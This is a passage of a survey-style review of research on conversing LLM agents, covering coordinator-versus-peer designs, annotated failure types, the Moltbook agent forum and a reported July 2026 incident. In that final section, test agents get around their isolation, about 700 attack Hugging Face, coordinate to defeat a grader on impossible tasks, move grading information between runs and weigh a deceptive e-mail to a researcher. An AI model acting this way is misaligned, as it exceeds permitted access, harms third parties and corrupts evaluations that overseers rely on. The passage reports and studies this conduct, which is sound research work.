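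Cursor therefore divided the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which complete them. In the final design, a planner can hand part of the project to a subplanner, and workers don't talk to each other. Each worker has its own copy of the code and sends a written report to the planner that set the task. Hundreds of agents worked this way on the browser for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code.

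Cursor did not run both arrangements on the same job under the same conditions, and it kept changing the instructions and the surrounding program as it went. Its report can therefore show that the equals failed and, if the company kept good logs, how they failed, but not how often equals fail or how much of the later success came from the planners. Lin writes that the instructions mattered more than the models or the program, so better instructions might also have helped the equals.

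The slowdown is mainly an argument against the lock, because twenty agents that all need the same lock will wait for each other whether or not they have a leader. The agents' avoidance of hard tasks is better evidence against organizing them as equals, because it continued after the lock was gone.

Cursor had trouble with central roles as well. One version had a single agent plan, assign, review and merge all the work. That agent sometimes stopped running workers for no apparent reason, or declared the job finished too early. Cursor also tried an integrator that checked every change, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

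Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in coordinators. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, they analysed failures in four coordinator-led systems and attributed only 32.4% to the workers and most of the rest to the coordinator. This means that a team depends heavily on its coordinator, but the same systems would not necessarily have done better without one, since some agent would still have had to make the difficult decisions.

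### Equals that succeeded

Some groups of coding agents have done well without a coordinator. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines that can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000.

According to Ars Technica's report *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026), each agent chose the problem that seemed most obvious and claimed it by writing a lock file. The group was nearly as large as Cursor's and also used locks, so neither equality nor locking necessarily halts a project.

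However, the agents got stuck when they all had to make Linux run. According to course slides from UT Austin, they all ran into the same bug and their fixes collided. Adding agents didn't help until the surrounding program gave each one different files. The agents could choose their own work when there were many separate problems, but they needed a job that looked like a single problem to be divided for them. Carlini's account has no control group, so we can't tell from it whether a coordinator would have been faster or cheaper.

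*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares groups of equals with teams that have a coordinator. In its system, DeLM, two or four equal agents share a list of tasks and a log of findings. The first agent proposes how to divide the work, but after that any agent can add tasks or claim open ones. Each agent can hold only one unfinished task at a time. An agent that finds an approach doesn't work records this in the log so that the others can avoid it. Agents can't change old log entries, so they add corrections as new ones.

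The researchers compared DeLM with a single coding agent, with the same agent directing subagents, and with AOrchestra, another coordinator-led system. The table shows what share of ten long terminal tasks and ten long programming tasks each system solved.

| Tasks and model | One agent | With subagents | AOrchestra | Two equals | Four equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, GPT-6 Astra | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.0% | 85.0% | 81.7% |
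| Terminal, Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 93.3% | 89.2% |
| Programming, GPT-6 Astra | 88.3% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Programming, Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.7% | 50.0% | 73.3% | 88.3% | 90.8% |

Two equals beat every alternative in all four tests. They also finished sooner than a main agent with subagents and cost a third to almost a half less. The main agent often had to wait for its subagents, which sometimes repeated each other's work. But with GPT-6 Astra, two equals cost 50% to 80% more than a single agent, so part of their advantage over one agent may come from extra computation.

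These results come from the system's own designers, who ran only ten tasks per benchmark, three times each, and chose tasks that had taken a single agent a long time. Some scores varied by more than ten points between runs. The 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 with subagents is partly due to a timeout that shut the program down when the main agent had waited ten minutes for its subagents.

On software repair, Mao and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Kim and colleagues, although both used problems from the same benchmark and tested Gemini 3 Flash. Two DeLM agents solved 63.7% of the problems, compared with 55.3% for AOrchestra at the same cost. In Kim's experiment, a single agent and a group of equals each solved 80% of a sample of 20 problems. DeLM may have had more room to improve, because the single agents in Mao's experiment solved only 49% to 55%. The groups of equals also worked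 differently, with Kim's agents debating in fixed rounds and Mao's working in parallel and reading the log when they needed it.

Mao and colleagues also removed parts of DeLM one at a time. Two agents that shared a log worked 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a single agent, but when they sent each other direct messages instead, they were only about as fast as one. The speed therefore came more from the shared log than from conversation. The gain in accuracy is harder to explain, because no single removal lowered the score by more than 3.3 points. It may come from several parts together, or from something common to all the versions, such as the instructions for agents to check their own work.

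*DynaHMRC* (2026) found a similar result in robotics. Teams of robots that planned for themselves generally did better than teams with a central planner. The researchers suggest that a summary of the whole team's situation can leave out or misstate what an individual robot has learned, such as that its path is blocked.

### What equals know about each other's work

A coordinator usually has information about the whole task, while each agent in a group of equals may have information about only its part. Comparing the two arrangements can therefore confuse the effect of authority with the effect of information. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by giving pairs of coding agents different requests for the same program.

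In some pairs, the requests can lead to conflicting edits. One agent might have to make a sort ignore capitalization, while the other has to make it descending. If both rewrite the same line, each change works alone but the two don't work together. In other pairs, the agents have to agree on an interface, such as the format for passing data between parts of the program. The pair succeeds only if the combined program meets both requests. The table shows success rates for Claude Opus 4.8, with the average of six set-ups using open-weight models in brackets.

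| Arrangement | Conflicting requests | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% (60%) | 86% (72%) |
| Coordinator with two subagents | 58% (46%) | 77% (59%) |
| Equals, unaware of each other | 16% (19%) | 57% (53%) |
| Equals that can send messages | 20% (24%) | 63% (66%) |
| Equals that also know each other's request | 56% (48%) | 83% (71%) |
| Equals that take turns, without messages | 54% (60%) | 77% (71%) |

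Agents working as equals did far worse than a coordinator on conflicting requests when they could only send each other messages. When each agent also knew the other's request and was told to solve both together, the equals did about as well as the coordinator on conflicting requests and better on shared interfaces. Most of the coordinator's advantage therefore came from knowing both requests from the start. The equals could have shared their requests by message, but they often read messages too late or not at all, and sometimes agreed on a design without carrying it out.

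Conversation was also an expensive way to reach this result. On conflicting requests, well-informed equals running on Claude Opus 4.8 cost 2.7 times as much as one agent, while a team with a coordinator cost 1.6 times as much. Taking turns cost only 1.2 times as much and worked nearly as well, because the second agent could see the first one's finished code. But Mediratta and colleagues consider taking turns impractical for large groups, because the last of a hundred agents would have to wait for the other 99.

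## How conversations between agents go wrong, from annotated transcripts

Success rates measure how often a group of agents fails, but not what went wrong in its conversation. To learn that, researchers read transcripts and label the mistakes in them. A transcript records the agents' messages, actions and, where available, written reasoning. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of labels that several later studies have adopted.

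### Fourteen types of failure

Six expert annotators began with 150 transcripts and no fixed categories. They noted what had gone wrong and grouped similar failures together. Three of them then labelled 15 transcripts independently, in several rounds, and clarified the definitions where they disagreed. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88.

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two raters agree on 90% of labels and chance alone would produce 60%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75. The correction matters because most types of failure are absent from most transcripts, so two raters who nearly always answered "absent" would often agree even if they missed the failures that did occur.

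OpenAI's o1 model then labelled all 1,642 transcripts, which came from seven systems. Its labels had a kappa of 0.77 with the human ones. The table gives shares of all the failures found, and one transcript can contain several.

| Group | Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task's instructions | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps already completed | 15.7% |
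| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation for no reason | 2.2% |
| | Not asking when something is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Drifting from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
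| Checking (23.5%) | Ending too early | 6.2% |
| | Missing or incomplete checks | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect checks | 9.1% |

Many of these failures could happen to an agent working alone. Those most clearly specific to dialogue are ignored messages, withheld information and unasked questions, which together make up less than 10% of failures. Poor checking is more common, at 17.3%, and it matters here because people hope that agents will catch each other's mistakes.

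In one example, an agent in charge of a phone app knew what username format a login required but didn't tell the supervisor agent, and the supervisor didn't ask. The two kept exchanging messages about failed logins until the task failed. In another example, a group of programming agents wrote a chess program and checked it only superficially, confirming that the code compiled but never testing it against the rules of chess.

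*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports many cases in which agents did not ask questions during puzzles they had to solve together. The largest cluster in its sample of failed runs was 109 cases, most often in a cube puzzle, where an agent moved without confirming the layout. In another 48 cases, agents did not confirm where the walls of a maze were.

### Facts that never reach the group

Withheld information may be much more common than the 0.85% figure suggests, because a reader can spot an omission only by knowing what each agent knew. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, controlled what each agent knew. Their test, HiddenBench, has 65 decision tasks with a "hidden profile", meaning that the facts every agent has favour a wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when the agents combine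 what each of them alone knows.

In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an evacuation. All four know that West City lies across a bridge and has hotels with supplies, that East Town lies beyond a tunnel and offers shelter, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy. They also know that a mudslide has blocked North Hill's walking trails, but that there is also a driveway. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire has blocked the truck. The agents must combine the first two facts to rule out the bridge and the last two to rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill as the right answer.

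Across 15 models, agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for agents. A vote on the agents' first answers would almost always have been wrong, so discussion worked better than separate answers here. But giving all the facts to one agent worked far better.

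The agents could use a fact once one of them had stated it. But they did not ask what the others might know, and they settled on the option that the shared facts supported. More rounds and different prompts did not remove the problem, and larger groups did worse. Human groups have the same weakness. A 2012 meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that they spend much more time discussing facts everyone has than facts only one member has.

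These tasks are deliberately misleading, so 30.1% doesn't estimate how well agents would do in ordinary work. The agents also didn't know that they had different information, though a designer could easily tell them. Li and colleagues found that a simple structured communication procedure improved the results substantially.

Even current models often fail to ask other agents for information they need. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs with models that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked for different people or organisations, each had its own private files, and they could look each other up in a directory. In most scenarios a lead agent submitted the final result, so these were not pure groups of equals. Whether an agent contacted another depended mainly on whether its instructions named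 the documents the other held. In one legal task, an agent reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report "because not provided", but it had never contacted the agent that had the report.

### Agents that take on their partner's role

An agent can also abandon its role and adopt the language or aims of its partner, which *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) counts as "echoing". The study had pairs of agents negotiate hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts, and added a medical consultation for comparison. Neither agent had authority over the other, but their interests differed.

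In one conversation, a customer's agent negotiating for a hotel room began to write like the hotel's agent and proposed a package. The hotel's agent accepted the package without correcting the mix-up. A human customer would probably have noticed it, but the only other participant was an agent trying to make a sale.

Echoing occurred in 5% to 70% of completed conversations, depending on the model and the type of deal, usually after seven or more turns. Customers' agents did it more often than sellers' agents. The researchers suggest that models learn mostly from text in which they play the part of the business, so the customer's part is unfamiliar. Instructing agents to represent only the customer's interests reduced echoing but did not eliminate it. Requiring replies in a structured format cut it to 9%.

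GPT-4o assigned the labels and agreed with human readers on 91.1% of 150 conversations. It had labelled half of the 150 as echoing, so chance agreement was 50%, and 91.1% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.82.

Echoing is a particular danger for cross-checking, because if a critic starts to write like the proposal's author, the group no longer has a critic. However, the experiments covered negotiation and advice, and did not measure how often echoing happens in research discussions.

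### Loops, early endings and drift

A conversation between equals has no natural end because no participant has the authority to close it. Agents that reply to every message also reply to thank-yous, as in the meeting experiment by Chugh and colleagues. Repeated steps and failure to recognise when to stop account for 28.1% of the failures in Cemri and colleagues' collection, although these labels also cover repetition unrelated to politeness.

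Agents can also keep asking for something after the others have replied that it is unavailable, as Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues observed. In teams that gained new members during the work, this sometimes spread until every agent was making inquiries and none submitted a result.

A limit on the number of messages stops a loop but can also cut off a useful exchange. Lead agents in the same study often submitted their work before the agents they had contacted could reply, and did so more often in larger teams. The software could not distinguish a slow reply from a deadlock.

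Agents may also wander from the task in long discussions. *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving* (Becker, 2024) tested discussions on summarising, translating, paraphrasing and answering several kinds of questions. Most groups agreed within two turns. When they talked for longer, scores fell on every task except questions that require a multi-step strategy. Becker attributes this to "problem drift", in which agents lose sight of strict requirements. In translation, for instance, they might polish a sentence until it reads well but no longer matches the original.

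Some of the decline may be due to the difficulty of the examples. Becker also found that agents talk longer about harder examples, which would have lower scores even if length did no harm. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the number of turns on the same questions.

Even among agents with equal status, those that wrote longer messages had more effect on the outcome, especially in summarising. A verbose agent can therefore dominate a discussion without being put in charge.

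### Repetition mistaken for confirmation

A claim can seem more credible just because several agents repeat it. In the street-light example, suppose agent A wrongly states that the road-safety grant paid only for lights, and B repeats this in its summary. C has now read the claim from two agents and may treat it as confirmed, even though B never looked at the records.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, call this "false corroboration from shared provenance". The danger follows from Estornell and Liu's theory, in which an agent treats each message as separate evidence. False corroboration differs from conformity because C may be weighing the evidence sensibly but miscounting the sources.

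Agents can guard against each other's errors by going back to the source, but Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues found no case in all their runs where an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim. Agents did sometimes redo a calculation. In one run, the lead agent accepted website text that another agent had quoted, without opening any of the four sites itself, and submitted its answer with the note "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions".

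False claims about what is possible spread in the same way. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a short program. The other agents accepted the claim, and none of them tried again.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related case in a chain of agents that estimated a probability. The later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another case, criticism from the other agents eliminated a correct minority view.

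Because an agent reads every message as input, a malicious instruction can spread through a group by the same routes as an honest mistake.

### Why orderly conversations can hide failure

Any of these failures can happen in a conversation that looks successful. Language models write fluent, polite messages whether or not the content is right, and the agents may still take turns, agree and submit a result. In the negotiation experiments, 93% of conversations ended in a completed deal, and every case of echoing that the researchers counted came from those conversations. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) calls this pattern "illusory coordination".

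A conversation can go wrong even when its final result passes a detailed inspection. In one dispute over a failed service, two agents submitted matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten checks of the outcome. But the supplier's agent scored only 4 out of 10 for its conduct, because it had revealed confidential information about the cause of the failure. In an example from Ma and colleagues, several service agents each grant a customer a credit within their own limit. The customer is satisfied, but together the credits exceed the company's cap.

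A misunderstanding lasts because it becomes part of the history that the agents read before every later message. Once an agent accepts a wrong claim, its next message builds on that claim, and the reply builds on that message. To correct the error, an agent has to doubt an earlier message, check it and persuade the others. A referee with access to the original records could do this at any point, but peers each see only part of the evidence and aren't responsible for looking for contradictions.

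Noticing a problem doesn't help if the agent that notices it can't act on it. In one software release, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the agent responsible for the release shipped the code anyway. In a shopping task, an agent saw that a warehouse list showed available units, contradicting the seller's claim to be out of stock, but it gave up the purchase without using this information.

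Adding a coordinator does not necessarily solve this, since the failed logins happened under a supervisor. Checks built into the procedure did work in these runs, such as a program that compares two results and reports a failure if they differ. Such a program can verify a calculation or a record, but it can't determine whether a research hypothesis is promising.

### How far to trust the labels

The kappa of 0.88 shows that trained annotators could apply the 14 definitions consistently to 15 transcripts. The frequencies are less certain because they depend on o1's labels and on which systems the researchers chose. Several of the seven systems give agents fixed roles, and one, Magentic-One, has a central coordinator. The frequencies therefore describe agent teams in general and may not hold for groups of equals.

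Annotators in other studies agreed less. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators marked which agent caused a failure and at which step, and agreement between their first labels was 0.72 and 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa. In *The Collaboration Tax*, agreement among four experts was only 0.398 on whether agents had properly established the facts they relied on. Judging what an agent should have known or confirmed is evidently harder than seeing that it repeated a step.

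Models used as labellers disagree with each other too. *BenchTrace* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Gemini 2.5 Flash on failures that both had found, and their kappa for the type of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across six tasks. The measured frequency of a failure type may therefore change considerably with a different labelling model.

A broad label can also cover very different events. *ToMAS* (2026) looked for cases that depend on what an agent should have understood about its partner, using the transcripts that Cemri and colleagues' collection marks as misalignment between agents. The search included 217 transcripts from one system alone and produced only 39 clear test items. Some transcripts may have been unsuitable for other reasons, but the result is a reason not to read the 32.3% as a measure of misunderstanding.

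A single transcript can't show what caused a failure, because a mistake in a failed run might also appear in successful runs. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *InconLens* that the same system may succeed on one run and fail on the next with identical input. The logs are also long and hard to compare. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared incorrect checks in failed and successful runs, using newer models in a system with a controller.

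| Model | Failed runs with an incorrect check | Successful runs with an incorrect check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Incorrect checks were more common in failed runs for all three models, but half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained one. Poor checking therefore persisted in models newer than those Cemri and colleagues sampled, which included GPT-4o and the older CodeLlama.

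Whether newer models make the other mistakes less often depends on the mistake. GPT-5 had the lowest average echoing rate of the reasoning models tested, but reasoning in general helped little. Models that reason before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for the others, and more reasoning effort made no difference. On HiddenBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did better than most, but neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well a group would pool its facts. Becker's results on drift date from 2024, before most of the models mentioned here existed.

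In the runs with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agents still left questions unasked, made circular requests and left claims unchecked. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues make no claim about how the failure rates differ between models, because they relied partly on automated labels and tested each model only in software suited to it.

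## Agents conversing without a set plan: public forums and the July 2026 incident

In almost all the studies so far, someone picked the agents, gave them a task and set up a way for them to talk. Agents also meet without a plan, on public forums and sometimes in systems whose owners wanted to keep them apart. These cases show what agents talk about when nobody has told them to talk, and whether some end up in charge. The cases are poor evidence on whether talking improves the agents' work, because nobody ran the same agents without letting them talk.

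### Conventions that nobody proposes

Agents in open conversation come to share habits, and this process is simple enough to study in a controlled experiment. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. At each step a program picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five games, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group.

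The groups still ended up with every agent using the same letter. With three of the four models this took at most 15 rounds, and groups of 200 agents settled about as fast.

Some letters won more often than others, even where agents had shown no significant preference in their first choice, so a test of first choices alone would have missed this bias. The researchers traced it in games with only two letters. Agents almost always kept a letter that had just matched and dropped one that hadn't, and a preference appeared by the third game. After one sequence of two failures, agents chose M 84.8% of the time. After the same sequence with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

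Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. Once this committed minority was large enough, the whole group switched to its letter. The minority had to be larger to displace a letter that groups tended to favour. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about a quarter of the group.

The agents exchanged single letters without giving reasons, and no letter was better than another, so following the others was not a mistake. The experiment is good evidence that peer agents can agree on a file format or a form of address without a coordinator, but much weaker evidence that a stubborn minority could persuade a group to abandon a hypothesis it had reasons to hold.

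### Moltbook: many comments, few conversations

Moltbook is a forum for agents, similar to Reddit, that opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, and people are supposed only to watch. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on its owner's computer and accounts. Text files set each agent's personality and list things for it to check regularly, and the usual set-up has the agent visit the forum every four hours or more and decide whether to write something. By 3 March the forum had 2.85 million registered agents and 12.1 million comments, according to Wieczorek (2026), in *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*

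The forum became famous because agents seemed to be founding a religion about crustaceans, writing manifestos against humanity and inventing a private language. Most activity there was less eventful. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that in the first days, 94.6% of posts received a comment, usually within half a minute, but only 6.5% of comments received a reply and no thread went more than five levels deep.

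The pattern persisted as the forum grew. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers 11.25 million comments, 93.4% of which responded to a post and not to another comment. When one agent commented on another's posts, the other commented back in only 2.7% of cases, down from 19.7% in the first few days. More than half of the comments were in 0.16% of the threads, which a handful of agents had filled with short, formulaic replies.

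A few very active accounts can distort such averages, but the typical agent also conversed little. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), the median agent wrote four posts or comments in all. The paper suggests that agents lacked ready-made skills for deeper exchanges. The schedule may also have contributed, since an agent that checks the newest posts every few hours can easily miss a reply to something it wrote the day before.

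Wieczorek collected 357 posts by agents about science and 2,526 replies to them. The agents' own memory, learning and self-reflection were prominent subjects, often mixed with philosophy, physics or mathematics, while posts about human culture drew less attention. He measured which topics were popular but didn't assess the quality of the ideas. Upvoting may have narrowed the discussion, because research cited in *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that agents drifted from their assigned roles towards the kind of content that got upvotes.

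### How far people steered the forum

People could intervene in Moltbook, although it was designed to have no human users in the loop and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it that way. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the forum claimed at the time, and the news site 404 Media found that outsiders could post as any agent.

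In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents' own activity from activity prompted by their owners. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner will prompt it to post at irregular times. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts about every four hours scores close to 0, and one whose gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores about 1.3. Li classified scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as showing human influence.

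Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest as somewhere in between. None of the six sensational trends that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments.

The 15.3% figure is probably too low, because an agent may visit on schedule but decide not to post, which also makes the gaps between its posts uneven. If it posted at random on half its visits, its score would be about 0.7, in the ambiguous range. Random skipping alone shouldn't push the score above 1, so it is less likely to explain the human-influenced group.

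Li's main check on the method used a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. In the first six hours afterward, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits Li's reading, but a person had to log each agent in, so the first agents to return may have been those with attentive owners. Irregular timing also showed no relation to promotional language or to the owner's profile. Li takes this to mean that the three measures capture different kinds of influence, but it leaves little independent support for the timing measure.

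Even so, the most startling posts are poor evidence of what agents do when left alone. The shallow threads are better evidence because Li also found them among autonomous agents. On a shared forum with no particular goal, the agents had very little discussion despite writing a great deal.

### A request for help

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing did have a goal, and their conversation went much further. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs that conversation from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, and OpenAI could redact unpublished information from their report. The record was too large for them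 to read, so AI agents did much of the searching and counting, and many of the figures are estimates.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 got around the restrictions that kept them apart, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

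The main message board began on the evening of 8 July. An agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 had concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents and left a short message where they might see it, asking for ideas. Other agents found the message and worked out how to post their own. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 more.

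By the end of 13 July the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages by their opening words, because the agents usually began each one with a label such as "ask" or "answer".

| Kind of message | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
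| Coordination | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4% |

(The table leaves out 5,161 files and a large number of fragments, most of them probably pieces of files.)

Agents asked for something in more than a quarter of the messages, whereas in controlled tests and office-style tasks they often fail to ask others for what they need. One likely reason for the difference is that the agents who wrote these messages were stuck and had already seen others answering questions. The labels also made it easy to see who was working on what.

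Replies could be useful even when an agent declined a request. One agent asked another to share a result that seemed relevant to its own task. The second agent explained that its result concerned a different problem, but offered to review the first agent's work if the first agent sent the exact details. Such an exchange would have been unusual on Moltbook.

### Shared tests and a shared mistake

The board also let agents test explanations against each other's observations. Some agents found that their working environment had suddenly reset and tried to work out why. An early theory was that memory had run short. Other agents then reported resets that happened when memory was plentiful, and the theory lost support. One agent eventually built a system that recorded resets automatically for everyone.

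This is the kind of cross-checking people hope for from a group of equals. A single agent would have seen too few resets to reject the theory. But the agents were also quick to see patterns. One predicted the next wave of resets from very little data and urged others to prepare, but the prediction failed. Another later predicted a wave and persuaded several agents to hurry their plans, but the wave didn't come at the predicted time.

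Some results required several agents. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't learn how that answer was graded. On the board, agents near the end of their runs arranged for information about the grading to reach agents still working. More than half a dozen agents helped prepare the attempt that recovered the most useful piece of this information.

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They can't tell how hard most of these results were to obtain, or how much of the coordination was a distraction. The agents never achieved their main aim, a general way to make the grader accept impossible tasks as solved.

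That aim rested on a mistake about the grading. Within hours, the agents had worked out answers that would have passed OpenAI's grading, but they had concluded from the paper introducing ExploitGym that a grader would also read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist, and new arrivals learned of it from the board as an established fact. The agents were good at testing each other's claims about things they could observe, such as resets, but they couldn't observe the grader directly.

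### HOLD, VETO and other rules

As the agents began to depend on shared files and tools, they developed a small vocabulary to avoid spoiling each other's work. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, and STOP to end an activity. The "owner" of a file or a line of work was the agent responsible for it.

In one case these rules worked well. A file that a team needed had vanished, and its owner didn't respond. Another agent on the team had a copy but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to replace the file. It recalled an earlier emergency in which an agent had waited and then acted, so it announced a countdown, received no veto and put the copy in place. When the owner returned, it thanked the agent for taking over.

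In other cases the rules hardly constrained anyone. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

New habits spread much as the letters did in the naming game, although here the agents could see what each habit was for. The board soon had so many entries that replies were hard to find. One agent created a separate mailbox for itself, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, created its own and told others how to write to it, and the idea caught on. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages in a way that others could verify. At least 19 agents signed a total of 429 messages this way, though at least one recipient acted on a signature without checking it.

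A veto could also stop an agent from doing something wrong. One agent considered sending a deceptive e-mail to a researcher to ask for access to a private data set, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the e-mail as unwanted contact with a real person, and the first dropped the plan. The agent that vetoed it had the same name as the one that had found the way into Hugging Face, so it evidently objected to deceiving a researcher but not to attacking a company.

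### How some agents came to lead

Nobody had appointed a coordinator, and every agent could still write to every other. Influence nevertheless became very unequal within a day.

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (the bracketed part is a redaction). PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and passed on its research. PHASEONE[big] reasoned that it should delegate the work, and began sending out assignments, eventually hundreds of them. It named owners for particular problems and gave agents different parts of a job to avoid duplication.

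In its active periods, PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become active. These figures are rough because they combine two ways of deciding what counts as an assignment. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that PHASEONE[big] had assigned, directly or through others. The sample is small, so the share among all agents could be anywhere from about a sixth to almost a half.

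The 10% share was large for a board with hundreds of agents, where an equal share would have been well below 1%, though a coordinator in a designed team gives out nearly all the work. PHASEONE[big] also had none of a designed coordinator's powers, such as stopping another agent, cutting its budget or preventing it from taking orders elsewhere. Its influence probably came from having a long time left to run, its predecessor's notes and an overview of what others were doing.

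Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. One of them, JAN183411, became an important coordinator after gaining deeper access to the company's systems. JAN183411 and an agent called LILY assigned others to separate parts of the attack, which the agents called "lanes". PHASEONE[big] also sent some assignments, but seemed to lose interest when they didn't produce what it was looking for.

The group had thus moved from equality towards something like a loose hierarchy with several leaders, without any change in who could talk to whom. It is unclear whether the group needed those leaders. All eleven agents that the analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped running by early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. But many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process ended their runs, so the decline doesn't show how losing only the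 leaders would have affected activity.

### Pressure to give up one's own task

Some of the experiments the board wanted could ruin the task of the agent that carried them out. PHASEONE[big] assigned several agents to recruit volunteers, and these recruiters looked for agents near the end of their budgets.

Agents often agreed, and some described agreeing as altruism towards their peers in their reasoning. One agent volunteered for a test that might crash its environment, announced what it was about to do and never reported back. The others waited, decided the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

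Other agents pressured those that hesitated. An agent called KAM1196A had promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent told it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. In its reasoning, KAM1196A was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget but concluded that fairness required it to go ahead. It is unclear from the transcripts whether it did. In another case, agents urged one with a very large budget left to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW", and it agreed.

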